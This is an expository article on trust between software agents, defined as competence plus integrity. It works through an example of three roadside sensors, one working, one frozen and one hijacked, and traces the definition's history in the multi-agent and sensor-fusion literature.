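# Trust between software agents as competence plus integrity: definitions, formal models and uses in distributed and sensor systems

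## Software agents, information sources and the problem of trust

In computer science, trust is one program's estimate of how far it can rely on another. Programs need these estimates when they act on information they did not gather themselves, as a route planner does when it uses traffic reports from cameras owned by someone else. A source deserves trust on a question when it can find the right answer and will report what it finds. Computer scientists call the ability competence and the willingness integrity, and the two appear together in otherwise very different work. *Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms* (2021) treats trust in someone as trust in their integrity combined with trust in their competence. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025), which is about combining sensor data from several agents, describes trust as a mixture of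 the "competency and integrity" of data.

### Agents in open systems

Huhns and Stephens, in *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents*, define an agent as an active object that can perceive, reason and act. Perceiving may mean just receiving messages, and acting just sending them, so the definition covers some very simple programs. It also covers the agents that organisations are now using, which are built around a large language model and repeatedly plan a step, take it and observe the outcome. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe these agents for the Australian government in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

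A multi-agent system consists of agents that share an environment and exchange messages. Huhns and Stephens reduce the messages to two basic types, queries and assertions. When one agent answers another's query with an assertion, the agent that asked receives a statement about the world that may or may not be true.

How an agent can deal with the problem of trust depends on who runs the system. Reid and colleagues grade systems by how much governance the agents share. In some, a single organisation governs every agent and can access any of them. In others, several organisations work under agreed rules. In "open" systems, as the term is used here, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority.

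*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) explains why agents need trust most in open systems. The agents belong to different owners with different aims. They come and go, and an agent that has cheated can leave and return under a new name, which is why Huhns, in *Agents on the Web*, emphasizes lasting identity. Even if all the agents stayed, none could learn everything about the others, because its storage, computing power and bandwidth are limited.

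An agent can sometimes avoid the problem of trust by checking what it is told. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to agents, points out that some work is easy to verify. Anyone can run a proof through a checker, so it hardly matters who supplied it. Most facts about the world are harder to check. To find out whether a road ten kilometres away is open, somebody has to go and look, and an agent asks because it cannot do that itself.

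Designers can also try to write the rules of an exchange so that participants gain nothing by lying. Ramchurn and colleagues treat this approach as complementary to trust between individual agents. Such rules are useful, but they do not prevent honest mistakes.

### Three sensors on one road

Suppose a navigation agent is guiding a delivery van towards a town. A storm has brought a tree down across the road ahead, and the agent has no information about it. It queries three roadside sensors, each a camera with a small computer attached, to find out whether anything blocks the road.

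The working sensor's camera shows the tree, and the sensor reports a blocked road. The faulty sensor's camera froze some weeks ago on a picture of empty tarmac. Its software reads that picture correctly and reports a clear road. The hijacked sensor has a perfectly good camera, which shows the tree, but an attacker has taken control of the software and makes it report a clear road. ("Lies" is convenient shorthand for this, though the lie is really the attacker's.)

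The agent has two messages saying the road is clear and one saying it is not, so a majority vote sends the van into the tree. Nothing in the two wrong messages distinguishes one from the other. An identity check does not help either, because both messages come from the sensors named in them.

Yet the two failures call for different responses. Resetting the frozen camera restores a good source. Resetting the hijacked sensor's camera changes nothing, because the camera was never the problem. Other agents have to exclude that sensor, that is, stop using its reports, until its owner has removed the attacker. The navigation agent can exclude a sensor by itself, but it depends on the sensor's owner for the repair, and in an open system the owner may be a stranger.

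A source's past accuracy is a limited guide to whether it can be trusted. If something blocks this road on one day in a hundred, a camera stuck on an image of the empty road is right on the other ninety-nine. An attacker can match that record by reporting the truth on those ninety-nine days and lying on the day the road is blocked. Ramchurn and colleagues raise a similar worry about strategic liars, which know how others rate them and adjust their behaviour to keep their ratings high.

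The same difficulty arises outside road systems. *An Approach for Detecting and Distinguishing Errors versus Attacks in Sensor Networks* (2006) presents a statistical method for separating faulty sensor data from malicious data, because a network must know which it has to start the right recovery. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulates an oil site with four wells and 15 instruments and compares the readings with a physical model of the site. At the main simulated site, the method raised an alarm for every ordinary attack, with a median delay of 1.7 hours. But it correctly named an attack as the cause only 42% of the time at the moment of the alarm, and 73% of the time six hours later.

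No method could have removed all of that confusion, because the simulation made some single-sensor faults and some single-sensor attacks nearly identical statistically. Attackers who kept their false readings consistent with the physical model were much more successful. The alarm went off in 45% of those episodes, and the method almost never attributed it to an attack.

Mistaking an attack for wear and mistaking wear for an attack both have costs, but not equal ones. On the illustrative price list that Aljumaily and colleagues drew up, sending a maintenance crew cost 1 unit if the instrument was worn and 50 if it was under attack. Calling in the security team cost 2 for an attack and 8 for a worn instrument. At these prices, acting on the most likely cause cost 8.80 units per episode on average, about twice as much as treating every alarm as an attack (4.28). The average fell to 3.18 when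 the system passed unclear cases to a human analyst and otherwise chose the action with the lowest expected cost, and to 2.56 when it waited six hours before deciding. The prices are invented and include no cost for waiting, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. The van's navigation agent cannot wait six hours, because it has to decide how much weight to give each sensor long before anyone has worked out what is wrong with it.

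Security engineers and trust researchers have each tended to study one half of this. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for buildings run by many agents, describes cybersecurity as dealing with whether an agent has been compromised, and computational trust as dealing with whether an uncompromised agent is competent and worth relying on. Under the two-part definition, a truster has to consider both questions about every source. This suits the navigation agent, which cannot tell in advance which kind of problem it faces.

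### Trust, trustworthiness, reputation and credibility

The navigation agent is the truster, since it has to decide how far to rely on reports from elsewhere, and each sensor is a source. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) calls the two parties trustor and trustee, and notes that the trustor must be able to make assessments and decisions, while the trustee can be anything, even a cryptographic key.

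**Trust** is the truster's estimate of a source, so two navigation agents with different experience may reasonably hold different estimates of the same sensor. The estimate is also separate from the decision to act on it. In Jøsang's example, a sensible person refuses to climb down an old rope from a third-floor window during a fire drill, but climbs down it in a real fire. The rope looks no stronger than before, but staying in the building has become more dangerous. Similarly, a parcel van might risk a road on a doubtful sensor report that an ambulance would ignore, even if both navigation agents hold the same estimate of the sensor.

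Low trust also differs from absent trust. A fourth sensor that the town installed yesterday has given nobody a reason to rely on it or to avoid it. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* calls this state "untrusted", as distinct from "distrusted". An agent still needs a starting trust value for a newcomer. PosoMAS's *Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, a short concept page, describes how this initial trust gives way to trust built on experience, and how trust fades if the two parties have no dealings for a while.

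Trust between software agents is a thinner notion than trust between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, many philosophers hold that trusting someone exposes a person to betrayal, whereas merely relying on an alarm clock can only lead to disappointment. Relying on a roadside sensor is closer to relying on the clock. Jøsang reports that the economist Oliver Williamson concluded that economic models should not use the word "trust", since reliability, utility and risk already describe what it would add. Jøsang replies that economic models of risk do not explain how to collect evidence about thousands of strangers, process it and distribute the results, and that someone has to build systems that do this.

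**Trustworthiness** is what the source is really like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Either can change suddenly without the other. Suppose the hijacked sensor had reported faithfully for three years before the attacker got in. The next morning it is no longer trustworthy, but every navigation agent still trusts it as much as the day before. The faulty sensor has the opposite problem after its repair, when it is a good source again but no agent uses it. Tomašev and colleagues call the matching of trust to a party's true capabilities "trust calibration". This is the goal, but the truster never observes trustworthiness directly, so it can only approach calibration through evidence.

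**Reputation** is an assessment of a source based on several agents' reports of their dealings with it. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, describe it as a collective perception that is slow to build and quick to damage. A navigation agent from out of town, with no history on this road, might ask twenty local agents about their experience with the three sensors, but it need not accept their answer. Jøsang observes that "I trust you despite your bad reputation" makes sense because the speaker may know something first-hand that the community does not. For example, an agent's van may have passed the repaired sensor an hour ago and found it accurate.

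Reputation does not solve the original problem, because it also consists of reports. The local agents may be mistaken, or may lie to make a rival look worse. They may also repeat one another. If one agent had a bad experience and five others pass the story on, the newcomer hears six complaints about one event. To prevent this, Jøsang requires agents to recommend only from first-hand experience, or else to remove the second-hand part first.

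**Credibility** is the likelihood that a single item of information is true, given its source. A source and its items can score quite differently. On a clear day, the faulty sensor's report of a clear road is true, but only by coincidence. A report from a sensor that the navigation agent barely trusts may become highly credible if two drivers on the spot independently report the same thing. Their independence matters. In *Trusted Autonomy*, Huhns and Buell (2002) rank items confirmed by separate sources above items that trace back to one source, however often others have passed them on.

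### Trust relative to a topic

How far the navigation agent should trust the working sensor depends on the subject. The sensor's camera is good at detecting a tree, a queue or a stalled lorry, but the sensor has no thermometer, so if its software also sends out a guess about ice on the road, that guess may be worthless. Jøsang calls the area that a trust relationship covers its scope, and gives an example of why it matters. Alice may rely on Bob as a child-minder, and Bob may rely on Eric as a mechanic, but that gives Alice no reason to leave her child with Eric. Philosophers also allow for scope when they treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X.

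An agent may trust a source only on narrow topics. In the model in *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014), an agent may trust a source to tell certain situations apart and not others, and it accepts only the part of a message that relies on the trusted distinctions. Suppose the working sensor reports that a landslide has blocked the road. Its camera can distinguish a blocked road from an open one, but its resolution is too low to reliably tell a landslide from a fallen tree. The navigation agent therefore accepts that something blocks the road but leaves open what it is. This is enough information to choose a route, but not to decide whether to send a chainsaw or a digger.

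Integrity may also vary by topic, but for a different reason. An attacker who wants vans to drive into a blocked road has no evident interest in falsifying the temperature, and may leave those readings alone so that the sensor still appears healthy. A truster could in principle ignore the hijacked sensor on traffic and still use it on weather, if it has a thermometer. Few would advise this, since the attacker could start falsifying the temperature at any moment. With a frozen camera, there is no attacker who could decide to corrupt the thermometer as well.

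A truster that keeps one score per sensor counts two hundred good traffic reports as evidence that the sensor's weather reading is reliable. Keeping separate scores for traffic by day, traffic at night and traffic in fog avoids that mistake, but each score may then be based on only three or four reports. No general rule determines how finely a truster should divide topics.

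## Where the two-part definition came from

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, by R. Spencer Hallyburton and Miroslav Pajic of Duke University, describes trust as "a mixture of the competency and integrity of data" and cites *Trusted Autonomy*, a 2002 magazine column by Michael Huhns and Duncan Buell. The citation matches the column's title, authors, volume and issue. Huhns (2025), in *All Publications and Presentations*, gives different page numbers, but there is only one such column. The column does not contain the quoted phrase, the word "competence" or the word "integrity", and Huhns and Buell never define trust as a sum of two parts. Calling the two-part definition "Huhns-style" therefore adopts a later reading of their column.

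Hallyburton and Pajic's phrase is also slightly odd because it ascribes competence to data, and a message, unlike a camera, has no abilities. "Integrity of data" is ambiguous too, since security engineers normally use "data integrity" to mean that nobody has tampered with the data. Hallyburton and Pajic do not make clear which sense they intend. In their formal definition, trust reflects whether information is consistent with physical laws and with the true state of the environment, which avoids the question. The frozen camera and the hijacked one both fail that test for the same reason.

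### What Huhns and his co-authors wrote

Huhns wrote regularly about software agents for the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*. A year before *Trusted Autonomy*, Buhler and Huhns (2001) asked in *Trust and Persistence* what other agents need in order to judge whether an agent is trustworthy. They answered that the agent has to last and that others have to be able to recognise it. An agent that operates for a long time can earn a reputation for "competence, timeliness, ease of use, and trustworthiness", whereas one that runs once and disappears leaves no record. The list names competence separately from trustworthiness, so an agent could apparently be trustworthy and still bad at its job, which the two-part definition rules out.

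An agent that buys goods could inherit its owner's credit rating, while one that gathers information would earn its reputation by searching thoroughly. Buhler and Huhns also saw an advantage in storing reputations outside the agents, as eBay did for sellers and Amazon for reviewers. Agents could then judge others they had never dealt with, and no agent would have to remember everything itself.

Buhler and Huhns's most original suggestion was a way to limit the harm done by rogue agents. They proposed that agents seek reputation through service to their society, as in a gift economy, where members gain standing through what they give away rather than what they own. Academic science works roughly like this, and so does open-source software, where programmers gain influence over a project by contributing to it. A rogue agent would arrive with no reputation and therefore little influence. To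 gain any, it would have to serve the society it meant to harm, and that service might outweigh the damage it did afterwards.

The word "might" is needed because the outcome depends on how much harm the eventual lie does. Suppose a newcomer must supply 200 good traffic reports before anyone listens to it, and each is worth 1 unit to the others. If its lie does 50 units of harm, they come out ahead. If the lie does 10,000 units of harm, the attacker has gained its influence with little effort relative to the damage. A hijacker does not need even that effort, because he takes over a sensor whose good record somebody else built. The column contains no experiment or calculation showing how often a society of agents comes out ahead.

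Much of Huhns and Buell's 2002 column is about people's trust in machines, and only part of it is about one program's trust in another's reports. They had in mind automated planners that schedule combat missions and spacecraft that operate for years without human contact. Nobody can test such systems fully, because nobody can foresee every situation they will meet, so people will "basically have to trust them".

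Huhns and Buell come nearest to the two-part definition when they contrast trust with security. For them, security deals with authenticating another party and authorising its actions, while trust is about that party "acting in your best interest and choosing the right actions" from among the authorised ones. Each roadside sensor is authorised to report either "blocked" or "clear", so security does not determine which one it reports.

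Choosing the right action takes competence, so that half of the passage fits. The other half fits less well, because acting in the truster's best interest shows goodwill, which is different from a willingness to report what the source believes is correct. A public weather station can honestly report its readings to a van without taking the van's interests into account.

Another passage gives the later reading some support. Huhns and Buell write that overlapping sources of information let a system detect and correct errors, "whether arising from inexact sensors, algorithmic mistakes, or disinformation". Inexact sensors and algorithmic mistakes are failures of competence, and disinformation is a failure of integrity. But Huhns and Buell mention them together because they think one remedy, redundancy, helps with all of them. Separating competence from integrity is useful because some remedies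 work for only one kind of failure, as when a reset fixes a frozen camera but not a hijacked one.

Huhns and Buell also sketched a way to compute credibility. Each item of information is a node in a graph, with an arrow to every item that depends on it, and each node carries one or more credibility values. They would trace an item back through a "come-from" tree and derive its credibility from the weighted credibility of the items behind it. For example, if a traffic website copies the hijacked sensor's report of a clear road and a radio bulletin copies the website, the credibility of both copies falls when other agents lose trust in the sensor.

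Starting values could differ, with items from inside a secured environment ranked above items from devices in the field, which someone may have physically tampered with since installation. Huhns and Buell acknowledged difficulties, including the computing power needed to compare every item with every other and the problem of adding a new item without starting again. They were describing a research plan and gave no formula for the weights. They allowed for several numbers per node but did not propose using one for a source's ability and another for its honesty.

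### Slow to gain, quick to lose

Huhns and Buell observed that trust and mistrust are often asymmetrical. A truster tends to want several favourable indicators before it relies on a source, but may withdraw its trust after a single unfavourable one. They explained this by the minimax principle of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that driving into the tree would mean a loss of 100 units for the van's owner, and a needless detour a loss of 5. The minimax choice is the detour unless the evidence rules out the tree, which takes several reports that agree. One contrary report is then enough to make the tree a possibility again. Huhns and Buell added that some situations call for the opposite attitude, because any chance of success outweighs the possible loss. For example, a rescue team with only one faint signal will probably follow it.

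Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), set out a numerical model of trust for artificial agents. It had already collected evidence of the same asymmetry from research on people. Marsh reports the view of the psychologists Boon and Holmes that people's trust drops sharply when a partner lets them down. He also draws on the sociologist Diego Gambetta to explain that trust is slow to return because someone who distrusts another person stops taking the risks that would show whether the distrust is justified.

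The same trap can keep a repaired sensor out of use, even where mistakes do little harm. An agent could avoid this by still recording an excluded sensor's reports and comparing them with what its vans find on the road.

However, a truster that dropped every source at its first error would soon have dropped most of the good ones. A sensor that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 reports. An attacker could also exploit the rule by planting one piece of false evidence against an honest source. The rule is easier to defend when the single sign points to dishonesty, such as a sensor sending contradictory reports to two vans at the same moment. An ordinary error is much weaker evidence about the next report. Huhns and Buell did not distinguish between kinds of indicator, and the two-part definition would have improved their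 argument here.

### Earlier and parallel definitions

Several other writers had divided trust into parts by 2002, but nothing in the two columns shows that Huhns drew on them. None of the seven references in *Trusted Autonomy* is a study of trust. They include two books by Isaac Asimov and works on web search, shared vocabularies for web pages and algorithms for comparing genetic sequences.

The oldest division among these works comes from sociology. Marsh summarises Bernard Barber's 1983 book *The Logic and Limits of Trust*, which describes trust as a set of expectations. One very general expectation is that the natural and moral order will persist. Two more specific ones are that people will perform their roles with technical competence and that they will meet their fiduciary duties, meaning duties to put someone else's interests before their own. A patient expects a surgeon to operate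 well and to recommend only operations that the patient needs. The patient can judge the surgeon's competence to some extent by results, but it is much harder to judge whether the advice was disinterested, because the surgeon knows much more.

Marsh did not carry this division over into his own definition of trust. In his model, an agent cooperates with another when its trust in that agent, in the situation at hand, exceeds a cooperation threshold. Competence helps to set the threshold, which in the first version of the model was:

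cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

For a task with a risk of 0.4 and an importance of 0.8, the threshold for cooperating is 0.4 if the other agent's perceived competence is 0.8, but 0.64 if its perceived competence is 0.5. A truster with trust of 0.5 in both agents would therefore cooperate with the first and refuse the second. The truster weighs competence alongside trust, rather than as part of it.

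Marsh later added the truster's general trust in the other agent to the competence figure. His model represents distrust by negative numbers, so a competence of 0.1 and a trust value of −0.6 add up to −0.5. The threshold in the example then drops to −0.64, and the truster may cooperate with an agent that it both distrusts and considers incompetent. Marsh called such results "clearly nonsensical" and suggested that he might remove the added term. Adding the two quantities lets a change in one distort the meaning of the other.

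A year later, the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. That willingness depends partly on three judgements about the other party: its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant area, benevolence is a disposition to act in the truster's interest, and integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues treat these judgements as causes of trust, whereas the two-part definition makes judgements of this kind part of trust itself.

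In their vocabulary, what Huhns and Buell call "acting in your best interest" is benevolence. Elsewhere in *Trusted Autonomy*, Huhns and Buell recommend giving agents an explicit ethics, which is closer to integrity. Their example is a robotic tank that values human life and so does not run over its own troops. The two-part definition leaves out benevolence, but this does little harm for many information sources. For example, a roadside sensor that broadcasts the same report to every passing vehicle cannot favour any of them.

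The closest match to the two-part definition appeared two years before Huhns and Buell's column, in Barber and Kim's *Belief Revision Process Based on Trust* (2000), presented at a workshop on deception, fraud and trust among agents in Barcelona. (K. Suzanne Barber is not the sociologist whom Marsh discusses.) Barber and Kim define trust as "confidence in the ability and intention of an information source to deliver correct information". Ability corresponds to competence and intention to integrity, and the definition is expressly about sources of information rather than business partners or surgeons. They explain that agents need this trust because no agent in their setting has access to the whole truth, so the quality of what an agent believes depends on where its information came from, however secure the system is.

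Barber and Kim would have been a better reference for Hallyburton and Pajic's phrase, but none of the 47 entries in the MATE bibliography is theirs. Barber and Kim also regarded reputation as an asset that a source builds through its dealings and has reason to protect. Buhler and Huhns described reputation as a currency nine months after the workshop, without citing Barber and Kim. Both pairs may have borrowed a familiar idea from economics.

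A later definition does have a documented source, since Ramchurn and colleagues adapted theirs from the economist Partha Dasgupta, whose work Marsh had also cited. They define trust as the belief that another party will do what it says it will, "being honest and reliable", or will return a favour, even though it could gain by defecting. Honesty and reliability seem to correspond to integrity and competence. But the definition suits trading partners better than sensors, because a frozen camera has no opportunity to defect and nothing to gain from a wrong report. The order of events also differs. A seller promises to deliver and then delivers or fails to, so a buyer can compare the result with the promise. A sensor observes the road before reporting on it, so the truster has to judge whether the report matches an observation that the truster never saw.

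## What competence and integrity mean, tested on hard cases

A sensor estimates the condition of the road and then sends a message to the navigation agent in a van, which receives only the message, not the estimate. Competence is how well the sensor makes the estimate, and integrity is whether the message matches it.

Amgoud and Demolombe (2014), in *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources*, name four virtues of a source. Two concern its view, since a "competent" source accepts only truths and a "vigilant" one misses none. The other two concern its message, since a "sincere" source reports only what it believes and a "cooperative" one reports all of it. A failure in any of the four could send the van into the tree, so the two-part definition has to cover them all.

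A source is therefore competent on a kind of question if it reaches the correct answer, without accepting false answers or missing true ones. It has integrity towards a truster if it reports the whole answer it takes to be correct when the truster asks or when the source has committed to report. The last condition is needed because a camera should not have to broadcast everything it sees.

### Competence and its neighbours

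Engineers often use "reliability" to mean something narrower than competence. Kiefhaber, in *Calculating and Aggregating Direct Trust and Reputation in Organic Computing Systems*, defines it as a system's capacity to remain available despite disturbances and partial failures. His software rates each computer in a network by the messages that go missing, and needs no information about what the computer does. The faulty roadside sensor would score very well because it answers every query on time. Kiefhaber therefore scores a computer's reliability separately from the accuracy of what it reports about others.

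In everyday English, a reliable source is one that is usually right. The word describes a source's record rather than its ability, so the frozen camera, which has an excellent record, counts as reliable even though it cannot see the road.

Kiefhaber uses "confidence" to mean how sure a truster is of its own score for a source. Confidence is lower when the truster's experiences are few, old or very mixed. The working sensor is just as competent after three reports as after three hundred, but an agent should be much surer of its score by then. In Kiefhaber's simulation, ten computers chose partners from a hundred others over 8,000 interactions. Adding confidence to a plain trust score raised the total benefit from 5,724 to 6,136 with the best settings, but cut it to 5,162 with the worst.

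Relevance depends on the truster's goals. Paglieri and Castelfranchi, in *Trust in Relevance*, call information relevant to a goal if it could support some step in pursuing it, such as choosing a plan or noticing that the goal is impossible. Relevance differs from usefulness. A code that opens a safe is worth much less if a thousand codes work than if only one does, but it is just as relevant to someone who wants the safe open. Bad news can be as relevant as good news, and a truster that ignored this would reward sources for telling it what it wants to hear.

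### Integrity and its neighbours

Benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the truster in Mayer and colleagues' model, can work against integrity. *Transparency* (2017) describes experiments by Levine and Schweitzer in which lies that benefited the person deceived increased trust, even among people who only watched. Amgoud and Demolombe give the example of a patient who trusts a doctor's competence but suspects that the doctor wants to shield him from bad news. So when the doctor tells him that he does not have cancer, the patient does not believe it.

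*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) distinguishes predictability, which is regularity of behaviour, from ability. A predictable agent can also be dishonest, such as a sensor that reports "clear" every day for an attacker's benefit.

A source that always answers can seem cooperative and still lack integrity. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) notes that people assert things they do not regard as true out of indifference as well as malice. A sensor whose software sends "clear" whenever the camera is off always answers. If its designer chose that default to avoid complaints about missing data, the fault lies in the message, because the sensor has no view of the road to report.

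Disagreement between computers is weak evidence that one of them is dishonest. Kiefhaber notes that a neighbour whose account of a third computer differs from one's own may have a worse connection to that computer.

### Honest sources and untampered data

In security engineering, data integrity means that a message has not been altered since it was written, while honesty concerns how the source behaved in writing it. The hijacked sensor's report of a clear road can carry a valid signature and arrive exactly as the attacker wrote it, so its data integrity is perfect. An honest sensor's warning can lose its data integrity if a radio fault garbles it on the way.

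Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, propose a network for sharing the positions of hospitals and civilians in war. They define integrity as covering a party's honesty, motivation and character, and they classify reporting errors as a competence problem and intentional errors as an integrity problem. They also apply the term to information, whose integrity may be high when it comes from a trusted source and low when it comes from an unknown bystander. A blockchain, a shared record that is extremely hard to alter afterwards, preserves false entries as well as true ones. In their view, it makes the exchange more dependable but does not settle questions of goodwill or integrity.

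When trust is defined as competence plus integrity, "integrity" means honesty, but "integrity of data" means freedom from tampering. Encryption and signatures can protect data from tampering, but they do not ensure that the sender is honest. For example, the threat model in Hallyburton and Pajic's *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* assumes an insider attacker who holds valid cryptographic keys.

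An attacker can also exploit the physical channel that a sensor observes, for example by hanging a photograph of an empty road in front of a working sensor's camera. Nobody has touched the software or the message, and the sensor faithfully reports what it observes. Its competence has failed, even though the cause is malicious. Malice is therefore a poor test of whether competence or integrity has failed. A better test is whether the error arose in the sensor's view of the road or in its message.

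### Silence, overconfidence and second-hand reports

An expert who knows the answer and stays silent says nothing false, but the silence can still do harm, depending on what the truster infers from it. In an example from Amgoud and Demolombe, a guard is supposed to warn residents when the lift breaks down. Residents who trust him to report every failure conclude from his silence that the lift is working.

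Suppose a roadside sensor likewise sends a message only when something blocks the road, catches 90% of blockages and never raises a false alarm. If the road is blocked on one day in a hundred, silence lowers the chance of a blockage to about one in a thousand. If the sensor is deliberately withholding its warnings, silence gives no information, so the chance is still one in a hundred, and an agent that trusts the sensor underestimates the danger about tenfold.

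If the sensor detected the tree but withheld its report, its integrity failed under the definition above, because it was committed to reporting. If it missed the tree, its competence failed. If it detected the tree and tried to report it but its radio had died, neither part of the definition covers the failure, unless competence includes delivering the report.

An expert who stays silent has not failed anyone if nobody asked and the expert never promised to speak. An open refusal is harder to classify. Huhns and Buell, in *Trusted Autonomy*, expect an autonomous agent to refuse a request that might harm its own interests. Under a strict reading of a definition based on willingness to report, every refusal is a lack of integrity. That seems harsh, since a refusal deceives no one and leaves the truster free to ask elsewhere. It is more sensible to record a refusal as no answer.

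A sincere source can be badly calibrated, meaning that its stated certainty does not match how often it is right. Suppose a sensor reports a 99% probability that the road is clear, but the road is clear in only 90% of such cases. If hitting a tree is a loss of 100 units and a needless detour is a loss of 5, driving on has an expected loss of 1 unit at the reported probability, so the agent drives on. At the true rate the expected loss is 10 units, so the agent should take the detour, even though the sensor is usually right about the road.

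This is a failure of competence on a second question, how often the sensor is right. *Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms* describes a related notion of confidence, in which an agent knows that if something were true, it would know it. This case doesn't require adding a third part to trust, but a truster has to score the sensor's accuracy separately from its ability to estimate that accuracy. With enough past reports, the truster can also correct the fault by reading "99%" as 90%, at least while the sensor's errors stay the same. If the sensor's makers knew the true figure and inflated it to sell more sensors, the same message would reflect a lack of integrity.

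An honest relay of corrupted data can be just as misleading. The traffic website that copies the hijacked sensor's report believes what it publishes, so its integrity is intact. But its competence on the state of the road is poor, because it cannot tell a good report from a planted one. Devitt and colleagues likewise count the spread of errors as a competence problem. However, if the website publishes "the sensor at the bridge reports a clear road", its statement is true and it has done its job as a relay. Without the attribution, it makes a claim about the road, for which it has no evidence of its own.

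Amgoud and Demolombe describe a stranger variant. A patient may accept a diagnosis from a doctor he considers neither competent nor sincere, because he believes that the doctor is only passing on the finding of a good assistant. Competence and integrity together are enough to make a source's reports worth believing, but a source can deliver true reports without having either. (A dishonest source can even do so by accident, when its mistakes cancel its lies.)

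### Divided loyalties and hijacked machines

Suppose a toll-road company owns the sensors on the free road beside its own. It earns more when drivers believe the free road is blocked. This conflict of interest is a reason to expect failures of integrity on particular answers, but it is not itself a failure, because the company may still report truthfully. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger in relying on other people comes from their interests, which overlap with one's own but rarely coincide, rather than from their incompetence. In their example, Joan is generally trustworthy on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

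Scores for each topic do not capture this. Paglieri and Castelfranchi imagine a suspicious wife who doubts her husband when he says he is innocent but believes him when he confesses. The topic is the same in both cases, but only the denial serves his interest. Similarly, the navigation agent should doubt the toll company's report that the free road is blocked but believe its report that the road is clear.

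Integrity can also vary with the truster. In *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) observe that in Mayer and colleagues' model, ability depends only on the party being trusted, while benevolence and integrity depend on both parties. The toll company's sensors might send honest reports to its own maintenance vans and misleading ones to everyone else's. That would be a failure of integrity, but if the sensors report honestly to everyone, drivers are no worse off even if the company cares nothing for them.

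In the hijacked sensor, the camera is competent but the source lacks integrity, provided that "the source" means everything that determines the message, including the attacker. If the source were only the camera, nothing would be wrong with it, yet the van would still get a false message. The attacker depends on the camera's competence, because he needs its view of the tree to know on which day to send a false report.

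The boundary is less clear if the attacker instead alters the image-recognition program so that it classifies fallen trees as road surface. The sensor then faithfully reports the program's wrong result, that the road is clear. The sensor has become incompetent if judged as a device, but it lacks integrity if judged together with the attacker. The second description is more useful because the attacker controls the error and can change it whenever he likes. A truster that had noticed only poor image recognition would keep using the sensor for other topics.

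A simple thermometer has no aims or motives, so it cannot be honest in the way a witness can. Integrity is still sometimes attributed to things, as in the definition quoted in *Pervasive Trust* (Bhargava, Lilien and colleagues, 2004), which describes trust as reliance on the integrity, ability or character of "a person or thing". One could define a thermometer's integrity as a match between the value it measures and the value it transmits. But then a software bug that drops the minus sign, turning −4 degrees into 4, would be a failure of integrity, although nobody intended it and an ordinary repair would fix it. That definition puts the fault in the wrong category for choosing a remedy.

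It makes more sense to say that a thermometer has no integrity of its own, and that the integrity that matters is that of whoever controls its messages. The truster then has to find out who can change the reports and what they would gain. For a sealed thermometer on the agent's own van, the answer may be nobody, and trust depends only on competence. For a networked sensor, the answer depends on its owner and on how easily an outsider could break in, and the truster can't learn either from the sensor's past readings.

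### Irrelevant truths and the dispute over a third part

Paglieri and Castelfranchi imagine asking a friend for a dinner recipe and being told that the weather in Bali is perfect for the beach. The reply is true and the friend believes it, so on a narrow reading both parts of the definition are satisfied, but the source is useless. In a less obvious case, someone planning to reach Rome by train or plane hears that John will not need his car all week and thinks this is irrelevant, until he realizes he could borrow the car. A truster cannot always judge relevance, which is why Paglieri and Castelfranchi think it calls for trust.

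They propose scoring three qualities: competence, understanding of what the truster needs, and honesty. A false report counts against competence or honesty, and an irrelevant one against understanding or honesty. They consider a deliberate evasion as dishonest as a lie. This extends *Trusting the messenger because of the message*, which divides the blame for bad information between a source's sincerity and its competence in particular domains.

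*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) follows Mayer and colleagues in treating ability, benevolence and integrity as qualities that can vary independently. Another example from Paglieri and Castelfranchi shows what benevolence adds to competence and integrity. A tourist in Rome asks the price of a ticket to Naples. The clerk says it costs ten euros, and adds that the platform has changed and the train leaves in five minutes. If the clerk had stated only the price, he would still have been competent and honest, but the tourist would have missed his train.

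Defenders of the two-part definition can reply that, for a source of information, both additions reduce to being able or willing to provide what the truster asked for. Sperber and colleagues require an informant to be competent and "benevolent", but by benevolence they mean only the intention to share genuine information with the audience, which amounts to integrity. *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025) similarly bases a source's credibility on its capacity to tell the truth and its intention to do so. On this view, understanding a question is one more competence. The friend who talked about Bali either misheard, a failure of ability, or did not want to share the recipe, a failure of will.

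The reply works well for the roadside sensors. The query "is the road blocked?" is hard to misunderstand, and benevolence adds nothing to a correct answer. Counting benevolence may even mislead the truster. A sensor that exaggerated the ice to make drivers slow down would be acting for their benefit, and its reports would deserve less weight, but a truster that counted benevolence would give them more.

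The reply is weaker when the truster does not know what to ask. The tourist had no reason to suspect a platform change, so he could not have asked about it. He could make a standing request for anything that might affect his journey, and the clerk's extra information would then be part of the answer. But much would depend on how well the clerk understood his plans, and someone can know the timetable perfectly while misjudging what a traveller needs. A single competence score for both skills would repeat the mistake of treating good traffic reports as evidence about the weather. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's separate score for understanding is therefore useful where sources volunteer information.

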